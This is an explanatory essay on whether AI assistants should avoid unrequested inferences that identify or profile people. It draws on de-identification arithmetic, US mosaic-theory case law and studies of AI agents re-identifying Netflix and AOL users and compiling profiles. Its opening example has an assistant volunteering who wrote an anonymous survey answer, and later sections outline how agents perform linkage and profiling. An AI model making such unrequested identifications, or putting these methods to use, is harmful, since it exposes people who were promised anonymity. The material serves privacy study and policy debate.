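# Should an AI assistant refrain from piecing together who people are when nobody asked?

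## What an unrequested aggregation inference is

AI assistants are programs that use large language models to help people write, search and analyse documents, many of which are about other people. Suppose an HR analyst asks an assistant why staff leave and uploads two files: a staff list with names, jobs, home districts and start dates, and the results of an anonymous employee survey. The assistant reports that people leave most often in their second year and that shift patterns matter more than pay. It then names a warehouse supervisor who it says almost certainly wrote the most bitter answer about management. The analyst never asked who wrote which answer, and the findings about turnover don't depend on it.

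That last remark is an unrequested aggregation inference. An aggregation inference is a conclusion about a person drawn by combining facts that do not support it individually. The supervisor's opinions can't be inferred from his job and district, and the survey answer has no name attached, so the answer can be linked to him only by combining the two files. The inference is unrequested because the user did not ask for it and the task does not need it. Under the disputed proposal, an assistant would by default make no unrequested aggregation inferences that identify or profile people. American lawyers have long argued over the mosaic theory, a related idea about government information gathering.

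Aggregation can identify a person or profile them. Identifying someone through linkage means matching an anonymous record or account to a particular person through details the two share, as in the survey. A profile is a collection of facts and inferences about one person, whose identity may already be known. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox might put together a colleague's calendar gaps, a pharmacy receipt and a changed lunch order, and note that she is probably pregnant.

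The survey case is invented but not far-fetched. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built test cases around requests of this kind and found that AI agents sometimes name people during ordinary analysis. Under their checklist, a realistic scenario has a plausible role (such as an HR audit analyst), a work product that requires both files, and no shared employee number or email address that would make the match trivial.

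### How harmless details narrow to one person

Linkage relies on quasi-identifiers, which are details such as a job, a district or a birth month that identify nobody alone but can do so in combination. The US standards agency NIST, in its September 2023 guidance on de-identifying government data, traces the idea to the 1990s. Agencies were releasing files about individuals after removing only the obvious identifiers, such as names and Social Security numbers, and researchers found that they could re-identify people by combining the remaining details. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) retells a well-known case in which gender, birth date and ZIP code, none of them sensitive, identified a governor's record in supposedly anonymous medical data. *Human-Centered Interactive Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) repeats an older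 estimate that the same three details single out 87% of US citizens.

Arithmetic shows why so few details are enough. For example, the owner of an anonymous account might live in a city of 200,000 adults and reveal four things about themselves in their posts.

| Cue | Share of adults | Expected matches if the cues are independent | Expected matches if all nurses work in health care |
|---|---|---|---|
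| None yet | | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Lives in a certain district | 1 in 50 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Works in health care | 1 in 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Is a nurse | 1 in 100 | 2 | 40 |
| Was born in March | 1 in 12 | about 0.17 | about 3.3 |

The general formula is k = n × p, where n is the population, p is the probability that a random member has all the traits, and k is the number of people expected to match. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, use it to estimate how exposed the writer of an online post is. The texts they studied revealed about four such traits each. They adapted the formula from k-anonymity, a property that the owner of a dataset can aim for, in which nobody can tell any record from at least k − 1 others by its quasi-identifiers.

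Somebody wrote the posts, so at least one person fits, and an expected count of 0.17 means that a second is unlikely. Each of the other 199,999 adults has a one in 1.2 million chance of matching all four cues, so the probability of at least one more match is about 15%. An assistant might name someone because that probability is low, but it is still too high for naming them to be safe.

In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor multiplied guessed frequencies for the traits of a couple seen leaving a robbery, such as a partly yellow car, a man with a mustache and a woman with a ponytail. He concluded that a couple had one chance in 12 million of matching them all. The Supreme Court of California overturned the conviction. In an appendix, it showed that even if the figure were right, with about 12 million couples in the area, there would be a chance of over 40% that a second couple fitted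 the description.

The court also objected to the multiplication. Multiplying is legitimate only if the traits are independent, which means that having one does not change the odds of having another. Real cues are seldom independent. Beards and mustaches tend to go together, as the court pointed out, and so do nursing and health care. If one adult in 20 works in health care and one in 100 is a nurse, then one health worker in five is a nurse, and the third cue leaves 40 people, while multiplication gives two. After the birth month there are still about three. An assistant that multiplied would treat a match as nearly certain and would be wrong more often than right. Traits that rarely occur together, such as being under 40 and having grandchildren, have the opposite effect and narrow the field faster than multiplication would.

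Zheng and colleagues reduce the problem by having a language model order the traits and estimate each one given those it depends on. When they asked models only to reason step by step, a typical mistake was to treat autism and social anxiety as unrelated. Their method came within a factor of five of the human annotators' figure 73% of the time. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, use a simplified version and acknowledge that its remaining independence assumption often makes k too low. They accept this because overstating the risk of identification is the safer mistake for someone deciding what to reveal, but a k that is too low is the more dangerous mistake for an assistant about to put a name to an anonymous record.

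The starting population matters as much as the cues. If the company in the opening case has 300 employees, a district that 1 in 50 of them share leaves six people, and a job that 1 in 20 share reduces that to 0.3. Two details are enough there, while the city example needed four. The staff list also supplies the names, and without such a second source a small k may be harmless. Zheng and colleagues note that even when k = 1, identifying the writer of a post takes someone who already knows a person fitting the description, perhaps a close friend. The analyst's upload put the assistant in roughly that friend's position.

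### Forming, confirming, storing and stating

Arguments about such cases often run together four things that an assistant can do with the supervisor's identity:

- form the inference, when comparing the two files yields him as the likely author;
- look for confirmation, for instance by opening his old appraisals or searching the web for his turns of phrase;
- store the conclusion, in a memory file or an extra column of the spreadsheet;
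- state it to the analyst, or act on it, say by leaving him off a list of candidates for promotion.

An assistant can stop after any of these steps. Ko and colleagues separate generating candidates from corroborating them. In their formal definition, an agent takes an anonymous artifact and some outside context and produces an identity hypothesis with the evidence for it. In their experiment with old search-engine logs, an agent worked out a rough profile of the user from the searches, then retrieved public pages until only one person remained. The search for confirmation turned the profile into a name. Unlike forming a guess, it also involves retrieving more information about the person.

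Storing an inference carries it beyond the task that produced it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) studies how people react to what a chatbot could infer about them, and treats generating, retaining and transmitting an inference as separate points at which users may want control. A norm against forming inferences would rule out much more than a norm against stating them, and compliance would be far harder to observe from outside.

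Monteiro and colleagues also distinguish memory, which holds what the user said, word for word or in paraphrase, from inference, which is what the system concluded. In their example, Alice wants help with an email asking her manager for sick leave. The system can remember that she woke up with a fever again because she typed it, but it has to infer, using general knowledge about illness and offices, that she may have a continuing health problem or feel pressed to work while ill. One email can be enough for that, so not every inference about a user is an aggregation inference. It becomes one when the system needs several facts, perhaps from different conversations, to reach it.

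Once stored, an inference is easy to confuse with something the user said. A saved guess that she has a chronic illness looks just like a saved note that she mentioned a daughter, unless the system records which one she stated. Later inferences may then build on the guess. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, describe a similar chain in systems that infer movement from a phone's motion sensor and then mood from the movement, and warn that errors may compound from one step to the next. They argue against the belief that AI can infer everything from everything, but even a false conclusion about an identifiable person can do damage.

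### What the task calls for

The same inference can be proper in one task and gratuitous in another. If the analyst asks who wrote the bitter answer, the inference is requested, and the question is whether the assistant should comply with the request. If the analyst asks the assistant to remove duplicate responses from the survey, it has to infer that certain forms came from the same person, even though nobody asked for that inference. The remark about the supervisor is neither requested nor needed, and the standing norm covers only inferences of this kind.

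Ko and colleagues vary the request but keep the same data, a file of purchases and a file of anonymous reviews. In one version the user asks whether customers who write reviews spend more over the long run. In another the user asks for any customer who appears in both files, and in a third the user names a customer and asks for that person's anonymous reviews. The last two requests plainly ask for linkage. An assistant could answer the spending question either by comparing groups of customers or by matching reviewers to buyers one at a time, and only the second method involves linkage. If "needed" covered every step of the method an assistant chose, almost any linkage would qualify. The word has to mean that the task can't be done adequately without the inference.

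An assistant that declines to make an unrequested inference usually just leaves it out, since there is no request to refuse. The analyst still gets the whole turnover analysis, without the sentence about the supervisor, and may never learn that anything was omitted. Refusal applies when a user does ask for the inference. Ko and colleagues tested a privacy instruction that requires the agent to refuse when a user wants a specific person found in anonymous data, and to offer group statistics instead. The same instruction bans linking records through shared attributes at all, which is closer to the standing norm.

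### Whose information it is

The data subject is the person the facts are about. In work with an assistant, this may be the user, a named third party or the unknown person behind an anonymous record.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) observes that the user in a conversation with an AI system is usually both the sender of the information and its subject. The people the user writes about become subjects too. Users reveal information about themselves gradually. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a question about knee pain reveals little until the assistant asks how the injury happened and the user explains when, where and during which sport. But users are at least present, so they can correct a wrong guess or object to a right one, and some will welcome a conclusion that improves the help they get.

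A named third party, like the colleague in the mailbox, has no such chance. The inference adds a new fact about someone whose name is already known. With an anonymous record, the inference adds a name to facts already on the page, and the person may have been frank only because they were promised anonymity. The warehouse supervisor is in both positions because he is named in one file and anonymous in the other, and linking the files removes the separation that protected him.

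European law gives some support to treating an unsigned answer as the personal data of whoever wrote it. In *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered comments that an EU agency had collected after a Spanish bank failed and had passed to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms. According to the legal journal eucrim, the court held that opinions are personal data of the people who express them, and that they may remain personal data for the body that collected them even if the recipient cannot tell who wrote what. An assistant that holds both the survey and the staff list is in a position more like the agency's than Deloitte's.

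Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can explain what goes wrong in the survey case even though both files reached the analyst properly. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, judged by the norms of the setting the information came from. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent or confidentiality. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, a critique of how AI researchers use the theory, insist that an analysis that leaves out any of the five is inconclusive. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a home address, which a shop's delivery team may have after checkout but its marketing team may not, though only the recipient differs. In the survey, an employee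 sends his employer an opinion about management, with himself as the subject and anonymity as the condition. The assistant's remark breaks that condition by giving the employer the same opinion with a name attached. Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that inference from individually appropriate flows can still produce an inappropriate one.

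## How courts came to judge facts in aggregate, and the objections

Long before AI assistants existed, American judges were considering how individually harmless facts can be revealing when combined. They first accepted this idea as a reason to keep government records secret. In 1989 the Supreme Court used it to protect a private person named in such records, and since 2010 courts have argued over whether it also limits what the police may learn by tracking someone.

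### Records that reveal more together

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, with exceptions that include national security. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the requesters wanted to know who had done research for MKULTRA, a secret CIA program on controlling human behavior. The Supreme Court allowed the agency to withhold the researchers' names. It also allowed the agency to withhold the names of their institutions, because a knowledgeable observer who learned that a project had run at a certain university could often deduce who had run it. In this report's terms, the institution was a quasi-identifier and the agency feared linkage.

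David Pozen criticized this use of the idea in his 2005 article *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. He accepted that adversaries piece scattered facts together, but objected that agencies had pressed the argument much harder since the attacks of September 11, 2001, in ways that nobody could prove wrong. Almost any document might supply a missing piece, and judges usually deferred to an agency's claim that a particular document did. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. His objection applies to any rule about facts that someone could combine, but it has less force against a rule about inferences that someone has actually drawn, because there is a definite conclusion to examine.

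The 1989 case, *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, concerned a compilation that already existed. A journalist and a press group had asked for the FBI's "rap sheet" on a businessman, a list of his arrests, charges and convictions. Most entries on a rap sheet are already public in some courthouse or police station. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the FBI could refuse, because releasing the sheet would invade the man's privacy. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) quotes the Court as seeing "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search might turn up around the country and a computerized summary in one place. The Court used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that scattered records have because few people make the effort to find them, even though anyone may see them. Compiling the records removes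 that protection without changing any entry.

### From 28 days to two hours

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. If what the police do is not a "search", the amendment does not require a warrant or any suspicion. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a search has included any intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

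Courts traditionally looked for that intrusion one act at a time, which Kerr, a law professor, calls the sequential approach. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court judges the moving and the writing separately. Under this approach, acts that are not searches individually can never add up to a search. Under the alternative, which Kerr named the mosaic theory in 2010, a court considers whether the acts amount to a search as a group.

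Five decisions about tracking show how the law moved.

| Decision | What the police used | Period | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Radio beeper in a car | One drive | No |
| *Maynard* (2010) | GPS tracker on a car | 28 days | Yes, because of the length |
| *Jones* (2012) | The same tracker | 28 days | Yes, because of a trespass; five justices thought long tracking was enough |
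| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell-tower records | 7 days or more | Yes; the Court left shorter periods open |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google location records | 2 hours | Yes, whatever the length |

In *Knotts*, officers used a beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search because the driver had shown his route to anyone who wanted to look. It added that different principles might apply if the police adopted "dragnet-type" methods.

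*Maynard* tested that reservation. Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, D.C., and investigators suspected him and his manager, Lawrence Maynard, of running a cocaine ring. They had a warrant to put a GPS device on the Jeep Jones drove, but they attached it a day late and outside the district the warrant covered, so the dispute became whether they had needed a warrant at all. The device produced over 2,000 pages of location data, which helped connect Jones to a house where agents found 97 kilograms of cocaine.

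The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia overturned Jones's conviction. Judge Douglas Ginsburg gave two separate reasons. The first was that Jones had never exposed a whole month of his trips to the public, because a passerby might see any one of them but the chance that a stranger would see them all was practically nil. The second was that the month revealed more than any single trip. A visit to a gynecologist discloses little about a woman, he wrote, but it discloses more when followed a few weeks later by a trip to a baby supply store. This is an aggregation inference, like the one about the colleague with the pharmacy receipt and the changed lunch order. Ginsburg cited *Reporters Committee* as precedent for treating the whole as more than its parts.

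When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones*, all nine justices agreed that there had been a search. The majority opinion relied on the physical trespass of attaching a device to the car and did not address aggregation. Five justices addressed it in two concurring opinions. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, based his test on how surprising the surveillance was. He accepted short-term tracking on public roads but thought that, for most crimes, nobody expects the police to log a car's every movement for a very long time. He declined to say where the line fell, but said four weeks was surely past it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor focused on how much power the surveillance gives the government, asking whether people expect it to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn "more or less at will" about their beliefs and sexual habits.

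In *Carpenter*, investigators of a series of robberies at Radio Shack stores tracked Timothy Carpenter without a tracking device, using phone-company records of the cell towers his phone had used. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a law-review note on the decision, reports that they obtained 12,898 location points. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. The Court refused to extend the rule to location records because it found them far more revealing and doubted that people share them voluntarily in any real sense when life without a phone is so hard. It held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that obtaining seven days of records intruded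 on it.

The facts of the Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) are closer to the survey case, because the police began with anonymous records and no suspect. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which makes a company search its location data for phones near a given place at a given time. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google first supplied records without names for 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of them, including movements beyond the 150-meter radius, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived ten minutes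 before the robbery and left for a residential area right after.

On June 29, 2026, the Court decided by six votes to three that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result because he considered the records Chatrie's property. The Court did not decide whether the warrant made the search lawful. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, concurring, would have held that it did not, at least at the second and third stages. The warrant gave no criteria for choosing whom to look at more closely, and she pointed out that the officers at first wanted fuller data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

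### A type of data or an amount?

The government argued in *Chatrie* that two hours of a person's movements reveal little about their life. Kagan answered that a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. She also denied that the Fourth Amendment had ever depended on quantity, since the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes. Officers who can pick the two hours in hindsight, from a database of everyone's movements, gain more from that choice than they lose from the short window.

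Alito dissented, although his opinion in *Jones* had rested on the difference between short-term and long-term tracking. He described the result as a new rule that the police need a warrant for any phone location data they obtain from a company, however short the period it covers. On that reading, protection now depends on the type of data rather than the amount.

This seems right as a description of what the police must do. The majority said outright that it did not matter that the period was only two hours. Kagan explained in a footnote why a threshold would not work. If the limit were six hours, she asked, could an officer request a whole morning of data, skip half an hour, and then request the whole afternoon? Would state and federal investigators of the same crime each get their own allowance?

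The reading is less convincing as an account of why location data has this protection. In *Carpenter*, and again in *Chatrie*, the Court reasoned that the stored records together form a nearly complete history of where a person has been. Kagan called the government's access to them "a virtual panopticon", after the prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. That is still an argument from aggregation, although the word "mosaic" does not appear in the majority opinion. But the Court now aggregates everything in the database, not only the part that officers took. Kagan's example of the psychiatrist does not depend on aggregation, since a single visit can be private on its own.

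A rule about types of data also requires drawing lines. Bank records remain outside the Fourth Amendment's protection, yet Alito observed that card payments can show which clinics, bars and churches a person goes to. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* treats the decision as narrow and incremental, but concedes that the Court has never fully explained why bank records are different. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), by contrast, calls the decision a massive victory for digital privacy.

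### Kerr's objections to the mosaic theory

Kerr wrote his critique in 2012, when courts had only *Maynard* and the *Jones* concurrences to rely on. He agreed that computers had given the police powers that the old rules were not designed for, and that judges might have to respond. But he thought aggregation was the wrong response, because it would require courts to settle four sets of questions that the sequential approach never raises.

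He first questioned which standard courts would apply. Ginsburg had asked what a stranger could have seen, Alito what people expect of the police, and Sotomayor what the government could learn at will. These tests can lead to different results in the same case, and each is vague. Most people know little about how the police work, for example, so it is hard to say what would surprise them. Courts would also have to decide which stage of surveillance creates the mosaic. They might find a search when officers gather a great many facts, when they enter the facts in a database, or only when somebody analyzes them.

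Kerr developed the problem of grouping most fully. If 28 days of tracking is too long, courts must still decide whether 14 days is, or 3.6. A tracker that switches on for one hour a day over 28 days might count as 28 days of surveillance or as 28 hours. One that takes a single reading a month hardly seems like surveillance at all, though it may stay on the car for years. If the limit is seven days, and the police track someone for five, give up, and return a few years later for three more, a court would have to decide whether the first five days still count. It would also have to decide whether and how to combine different methods, such as six days of GPS, three days of cell-tower records and one day of watching in person. Lists of phone calls, emails or card purchases can expose a person's life without any location data, so courts would need a reason to limit the theory to movements.

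A court that found a mosaic search would then have to decide when such a search is reasonable. Courts usually decide this by the place searched. Searching a home ordinarily requires a warrant, while searching a car requires good grounds but no warrant. A warrant must describe the place to be searched, but a mosaic has no single place. The police would also have to show probable cause, meaning a fair probability, and Kerr asked what they should have to show was probable. He described a 2011 Maryland case in which investigators showed that tracking a phone would probably lead them to a fugitive. The judge refused the warrant because the man's whereabouts were not themselves evidence of a crime.

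The last set of questions concerned remedies. Courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained through an unlawful search. If the limit is seven days and officers track a car for ten, a court might exclude the evidence from all ten days or only from the last three. Evidence from the second day is especially awkward, because collecting it was lawful at the time and became part of a search only because the officers kept tracking the car. People can challenge only searches that violated their own rights, and Kerr cited a heroin case in which three suspects shared three cars that the police had tracked for different periods. It was unclear which of the men could challenge which tracking.

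Kerr doubted that courts could answer all this before the technology changed again. He also worried that a partial constitutional rule would discourage legislatures from writing better ones. Congress had passed laws on financial privacy and on recording dialed numbers after the Court left bank records and dialed numbers unprotected. But two bills on GPS tracking appeared to have stalled in the months after *Jones*, although Kerr admitted that this was very modest evidence.

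Kerr proposed that courts keep judging each act separately and, where a technique had become too powerful, rule that using it is always a search. His model was *Katz*, in which the justices treated all bugging of a phone booth as a search, rather than allowing it for a short time and forbidding it after some unstated number of hours. He called the mosaic theory an "awkward halfway measure" between always treating a technique as a search and never doing so.

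*Chatrie* supports Kerr on several points. Kagan's puzzles about clocks that reset and investigations that overlap closely resemble his, and the Court avoided them as he had recommended, by treating the technique as a search however long it lasts. But he had not foreseen the outcome. He had filed a brief on the government's side, and in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* he called the opinion surprising and said that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes. Events also support his worry about the courts' speed. Google began storing Location History on users' own devices in July 2025 and says that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data, so the Court ruled on a procedure that had already ended. However, that delay is equally an argument against the always-or-never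 rulings he preferred.

### The replies

Defenders of the mosaic theory at first gave few details about how it would work. One group of scholars wrote that answering such questions "is why we have judges", and Kerr replied that people who propose a theory should be able to explain how it works. He gave more credit to Christopher Slobogin, who drafted a model law with different requirements for different periods, such as 20 minutes or 48 hours. Because it was a statute, it could draw arbitrary lines that a court would struggle to justify.

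David Gray and Danielle Citron replied with a test that, as *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* summarizes it, depends on how the police gather information, not on how much they gather in a particular case. If a technology's capabilities, scale and cost make broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible, every use of it is a search. This avoids Kerr's questions about duration, but it also covers uses that reveal almost nothing. Kerr later proposed something similar, which he called the Source Rule. Under it, learning any fact from a protected kind of record is a search. A record qualifies if nobody could have collected it before the digital age, if people create it without meaningful choice, and if it tends to give an intimate picture of someone's life.

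*The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* argues that the Court in *Carpenter* first asked whether the data could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy when aggregated, and only then whether the amount in the case had done so. The *Jones* concurrences had treated both as a single question. The order affects results. In *People v. Edwards*, a court compared two days of cell-tower records to a snapshot and found no search. In *People v. Simpson*, a court that began with the nature of the data thought three days hardly different from seven and found a search. The court in *Sims v. State* took both steps, finding that real-time phone tracking could in principle be a search but that less than three hours of it was too little. The court in *State v. Muhammad* refused to take the second step because judging the amount case by case would create practical problems.

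Only fifteen Fourth Amendment cases between *Carpenter* and late March 2021 used the word "mosaic", by the count in *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, but many courts applied the theory without naming it. Some looked first at the nature of the data, and some also weighed the amount. The judges who weighed the amount still managed to decide cases, which partly answers Kerr's prediction that the theory would be very hard to administer. It does not show that they weighed it consistently, as *Edwards* and *Simpson* illustrate. The court in *Chatrie* has since taken the same position as the court in *Muhammad*, at least for location records, and the result in *Sims* is now hard to defend.

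### How far the analogy reaches

All the tracking cases concern the state. The Fourth Amendment binds only the government and those acting as its agents, so an employer that unmasks the author of a survey answer does not violate it, and neither does the assistant that helps. European data-protection law is a closer parallel because it also binds private companies. The difference affects the reasons for the law as well as whom it binds. Kagan's panopticon is frightening partly because the watcher can prosecute people. An employer has power over the warehouse supervisor too, but an argument about police power does not automatically apply to every user of an AI model.

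A second difference is the stage of surveillance that the law regulates. Kerr divides surveillance into acquiring information, analyzing it, and using or disclosing it, and notes that Fourth Amendment law has traditionally dealt only with acquisition. Once officers lawfully have the facts, they may generally combine them as they like, and piecing clues together used to count as good police work. In the survey case, the analyst has uploaded both files before the assistant draws any conclusion, so acquisition, the stage that most concerns the courts, is already over. It would resume only if the assistant searched for confirmation.

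The mosaic theory might have extended the law to analysis, since Alito wrote in *Jones* about cataloguing movements and Sotomayor about aggregating them, both of which happen after collection. But in *Chatrie* the Supreme Court placed the search at the moment when the police acquired the data, so it did not need to decide whether combining facts already in hand, as an assistant does when it compares two files, can itself be a search. Kerr's questions about grouping also apply to assistants, because anyone who writes a rule for them must say which facts count together and for how long.

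The police also want the conclusions they draw. Much of the legal argument weighs a suspect's privacy against the need to solve a crime, and no such need supports an inference nobody requested. In one way, *Reporters Committee* is closer to the assistant's situation than the tracking cases are, because the FBI already held the facts and the dispute was about passing them on. Even there, somebody had asked for the record, and the ruling did not stop the FBI from compiling such records and using them itself.

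## The case for a standing norm

The standing norm would go further than the ruling in *Reporters Committee*, because an assistant following it would not compile a record like the FBI's at all unless the user asked for it or the task required it. Four independent arguments support going that far, though each faces a serious objection.

### Combining facts produces new information

Profiling someone from public sources can reveal facts that none of those sources states, so it is an incomplete defense to say that the facts were already public. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a volunteer who let an AI agent read the posts on their public hobby account. Many posts came from cafes around the volunteer's workplace in one city, weekend posts came regularly from a second city, and the posts from both cities included reviews of expensive restaurants. From these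 posts the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed the conclusions and was deeply shocked.

Chen and colleagues divide what a stranger can learn about someone into three tiers. Directly identifiable information, such as an email address, can be found with an ordinary search. Contextually inferred information comes from reading a single source closely. For example, a blogger's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" reveals that she lives in Melbourne. Aggregated mosaic information comes from combining several sources and appears in none of them, so it corresponds to an aggregation inference.

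To find out whether people see these tiers differently, the researchers gave 60 participants six scenarios, including a workplace, a dating service and a neighborhood, and asked how serious an invasion of privacy it would be for a stranger to have each kind of information. The ratings rose from tier to tier, and aggregated information scored highest. The participants came from institutional mailing lists and academic networks, so they may not represent the wider public. They also disagreed about whether a stranger who systematically profiles someone from public data is invading that person's privacy, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to a very severe one.

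Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, offer a way to measure how much new information a match produces. They start with the few things an outsider knows about someone, such as two films she has rated, and ask how much of her full record the outsider can recover. In their definition, the outsider can (θ, ω)-deanonymize a database if, for a record r picked at random, some method finds a record r′ for which

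Pr[Sim(r, r′) ≥ θ] ≥ ω.

Sim measures the similarity of two records from 0 to 1. With θ = 0.9 and ω = 0.8, the outsider ends up with a record at least 0.9 similar to the person's own in at least 80% of cases. An outsider who began with two films from someone's record might finish with two hundred. The outsider would then have learned 198 new facts about that person, even if anyone could have downloaded the database.

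The participants who saw no invasion have a respectable argument. If a conclusion follows from facts a person chose to publish, the person has in effect published the conclusion too, and whoever draws it has only paid attention. People draw such conclusions about their neighbors every day, and a rule against doing so seems to forbid ordinary thinking.

But such conclusions rarely follow from the published facts alone. The agent needed to know what restaurants cost and why people spend weekends in another city, and even then its conclusions were only probable. People also cannot choose to publish something they do not foresee, and the volunteer plainly had not foreseen this. As for neighbors, the norm restricts what a product does by default and leaves its users free to think what they like. The fact that information is public therefore does not settle whether an assistant should combine it.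 Many combinations are harmless, though, and this argument gives no reason to avoid those.

### Effort no longer protects people

Practical obscurity protects people only while finding and combining records takes effort. In 2006, two companies learned that this could take less effort than they had assumed.

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published a sample of its users' searches, with a random number in place of each screen name. Within days *The New York Times* had identified user 4417749. Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006) quotes the newspaper's account. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular subdivision. These searches led the newspaper to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed they were hers when a reporter read some of them to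 her.

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. To help contestants, it released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names. Netflix assured the public that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of it.

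Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that a few film ratings can be enough to identify a Netflix subscriber's record. They scored every record against what an outsider might know about one subscriber, giving each film the weight 1/log n, where n is the number of subscribers who had rated it. A film with 100 ratings thus counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. They accepted the best match only if it beat the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. Eight ratings singled out 99% of records, even with two of the eight wrong and the dates off by up to two weeks. Two ratings, with dates accurate to three days, singled out 68%. For the other 32%, the remaining uncertainty was about three bits, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely people. Using the Internet Movie Database as their outside source, they found the records of known users and could see their apparent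 political preferences. According to the advocacy group EPIC, Netflix later canceled a second contest after the Federal Trade Commission raised concerns and a lawsuit alleged invasion of privacy.

Ohm (2009), in *Broken Promises of Privacy*, concluded that nearly every privacy law rested on a mistaken faith in anonymization. Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, replied to two defenders of anonymization that there was no evidence it worked in theory or in practice. Even so, re-identifying people took skill, because somebody had to design a scoring method or follow up leads.

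Ko and colleagues tested whether AI agents remove that requirement. In their Netflix rerun, they drew pools of 1,000 subscribers and took between two and eight ratings from each person's record. They added noise by moving half the ratings by one star and shifting dates by up to 21 days. The agents had no web access and only a plain-language instruction to compare films, ratings and dates. The table gives the share of people whose record each method found. The classical method has a range because it was run with two settings, which allowed dates to differ by 14 or 21 days.

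| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

A general-purpose agent roughly matched a specialized attack without anyone having to design one, which matters more than its lead over the classical method with two ratings (79.2% to 56.0%). That lead is somewhat inflated. The 56.0% comes from the classical method's 14-day setting, which was too strict for dates that could be 21 days off. The pool also always contained the right person, so an agent lost nothing by committing to its best guess, while the classical method is designed to declare no match when the evidence is weak. Claude 4.5, which often left several candidates unresolved, did no better than the classical method with two ratings.

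For the AOL rerun, Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for their own names and chose 40 in which the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests kept recurring. In ten cases, a Gemini agent with web access named someone and the researchers found independent public evidence for the match. Some of these people had searched for matters connected with their own business, which public registries also recorded. Others had looked up a competition or creative project that listed them by name. The researchers picked promising histories, so ten out of 40 is not an estimate for search histories in general. Unlike Thelma Arnold, these people did not confirm that the searches were theirs.

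Chen and colleagues measured how cheaply an agent can profile a named person. Their auditing agent, IcebergExplorer, starts with a name and an affiliation, writes search queries, and scores each result for relevance, novelty and likely value. It opens the promising pages and checks that they concern the right person before it adds, corrects or deletes facts in a running profile. At the end of each round, it looks for conclusions it can draw from several sources together and decides what to search for next, for up to five rounds. The researchers first tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists and compared it with PhD students doing the same work by hand.

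| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| PhD students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues summarize their results as over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3. No single row of their results shows all three, since the cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose runs took 21 minutes. A second test, with 30 volunteers from varied occupations, supports the claims about speed and accuracy. The GPT-4.1 version took six minutes on average, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of its facts.

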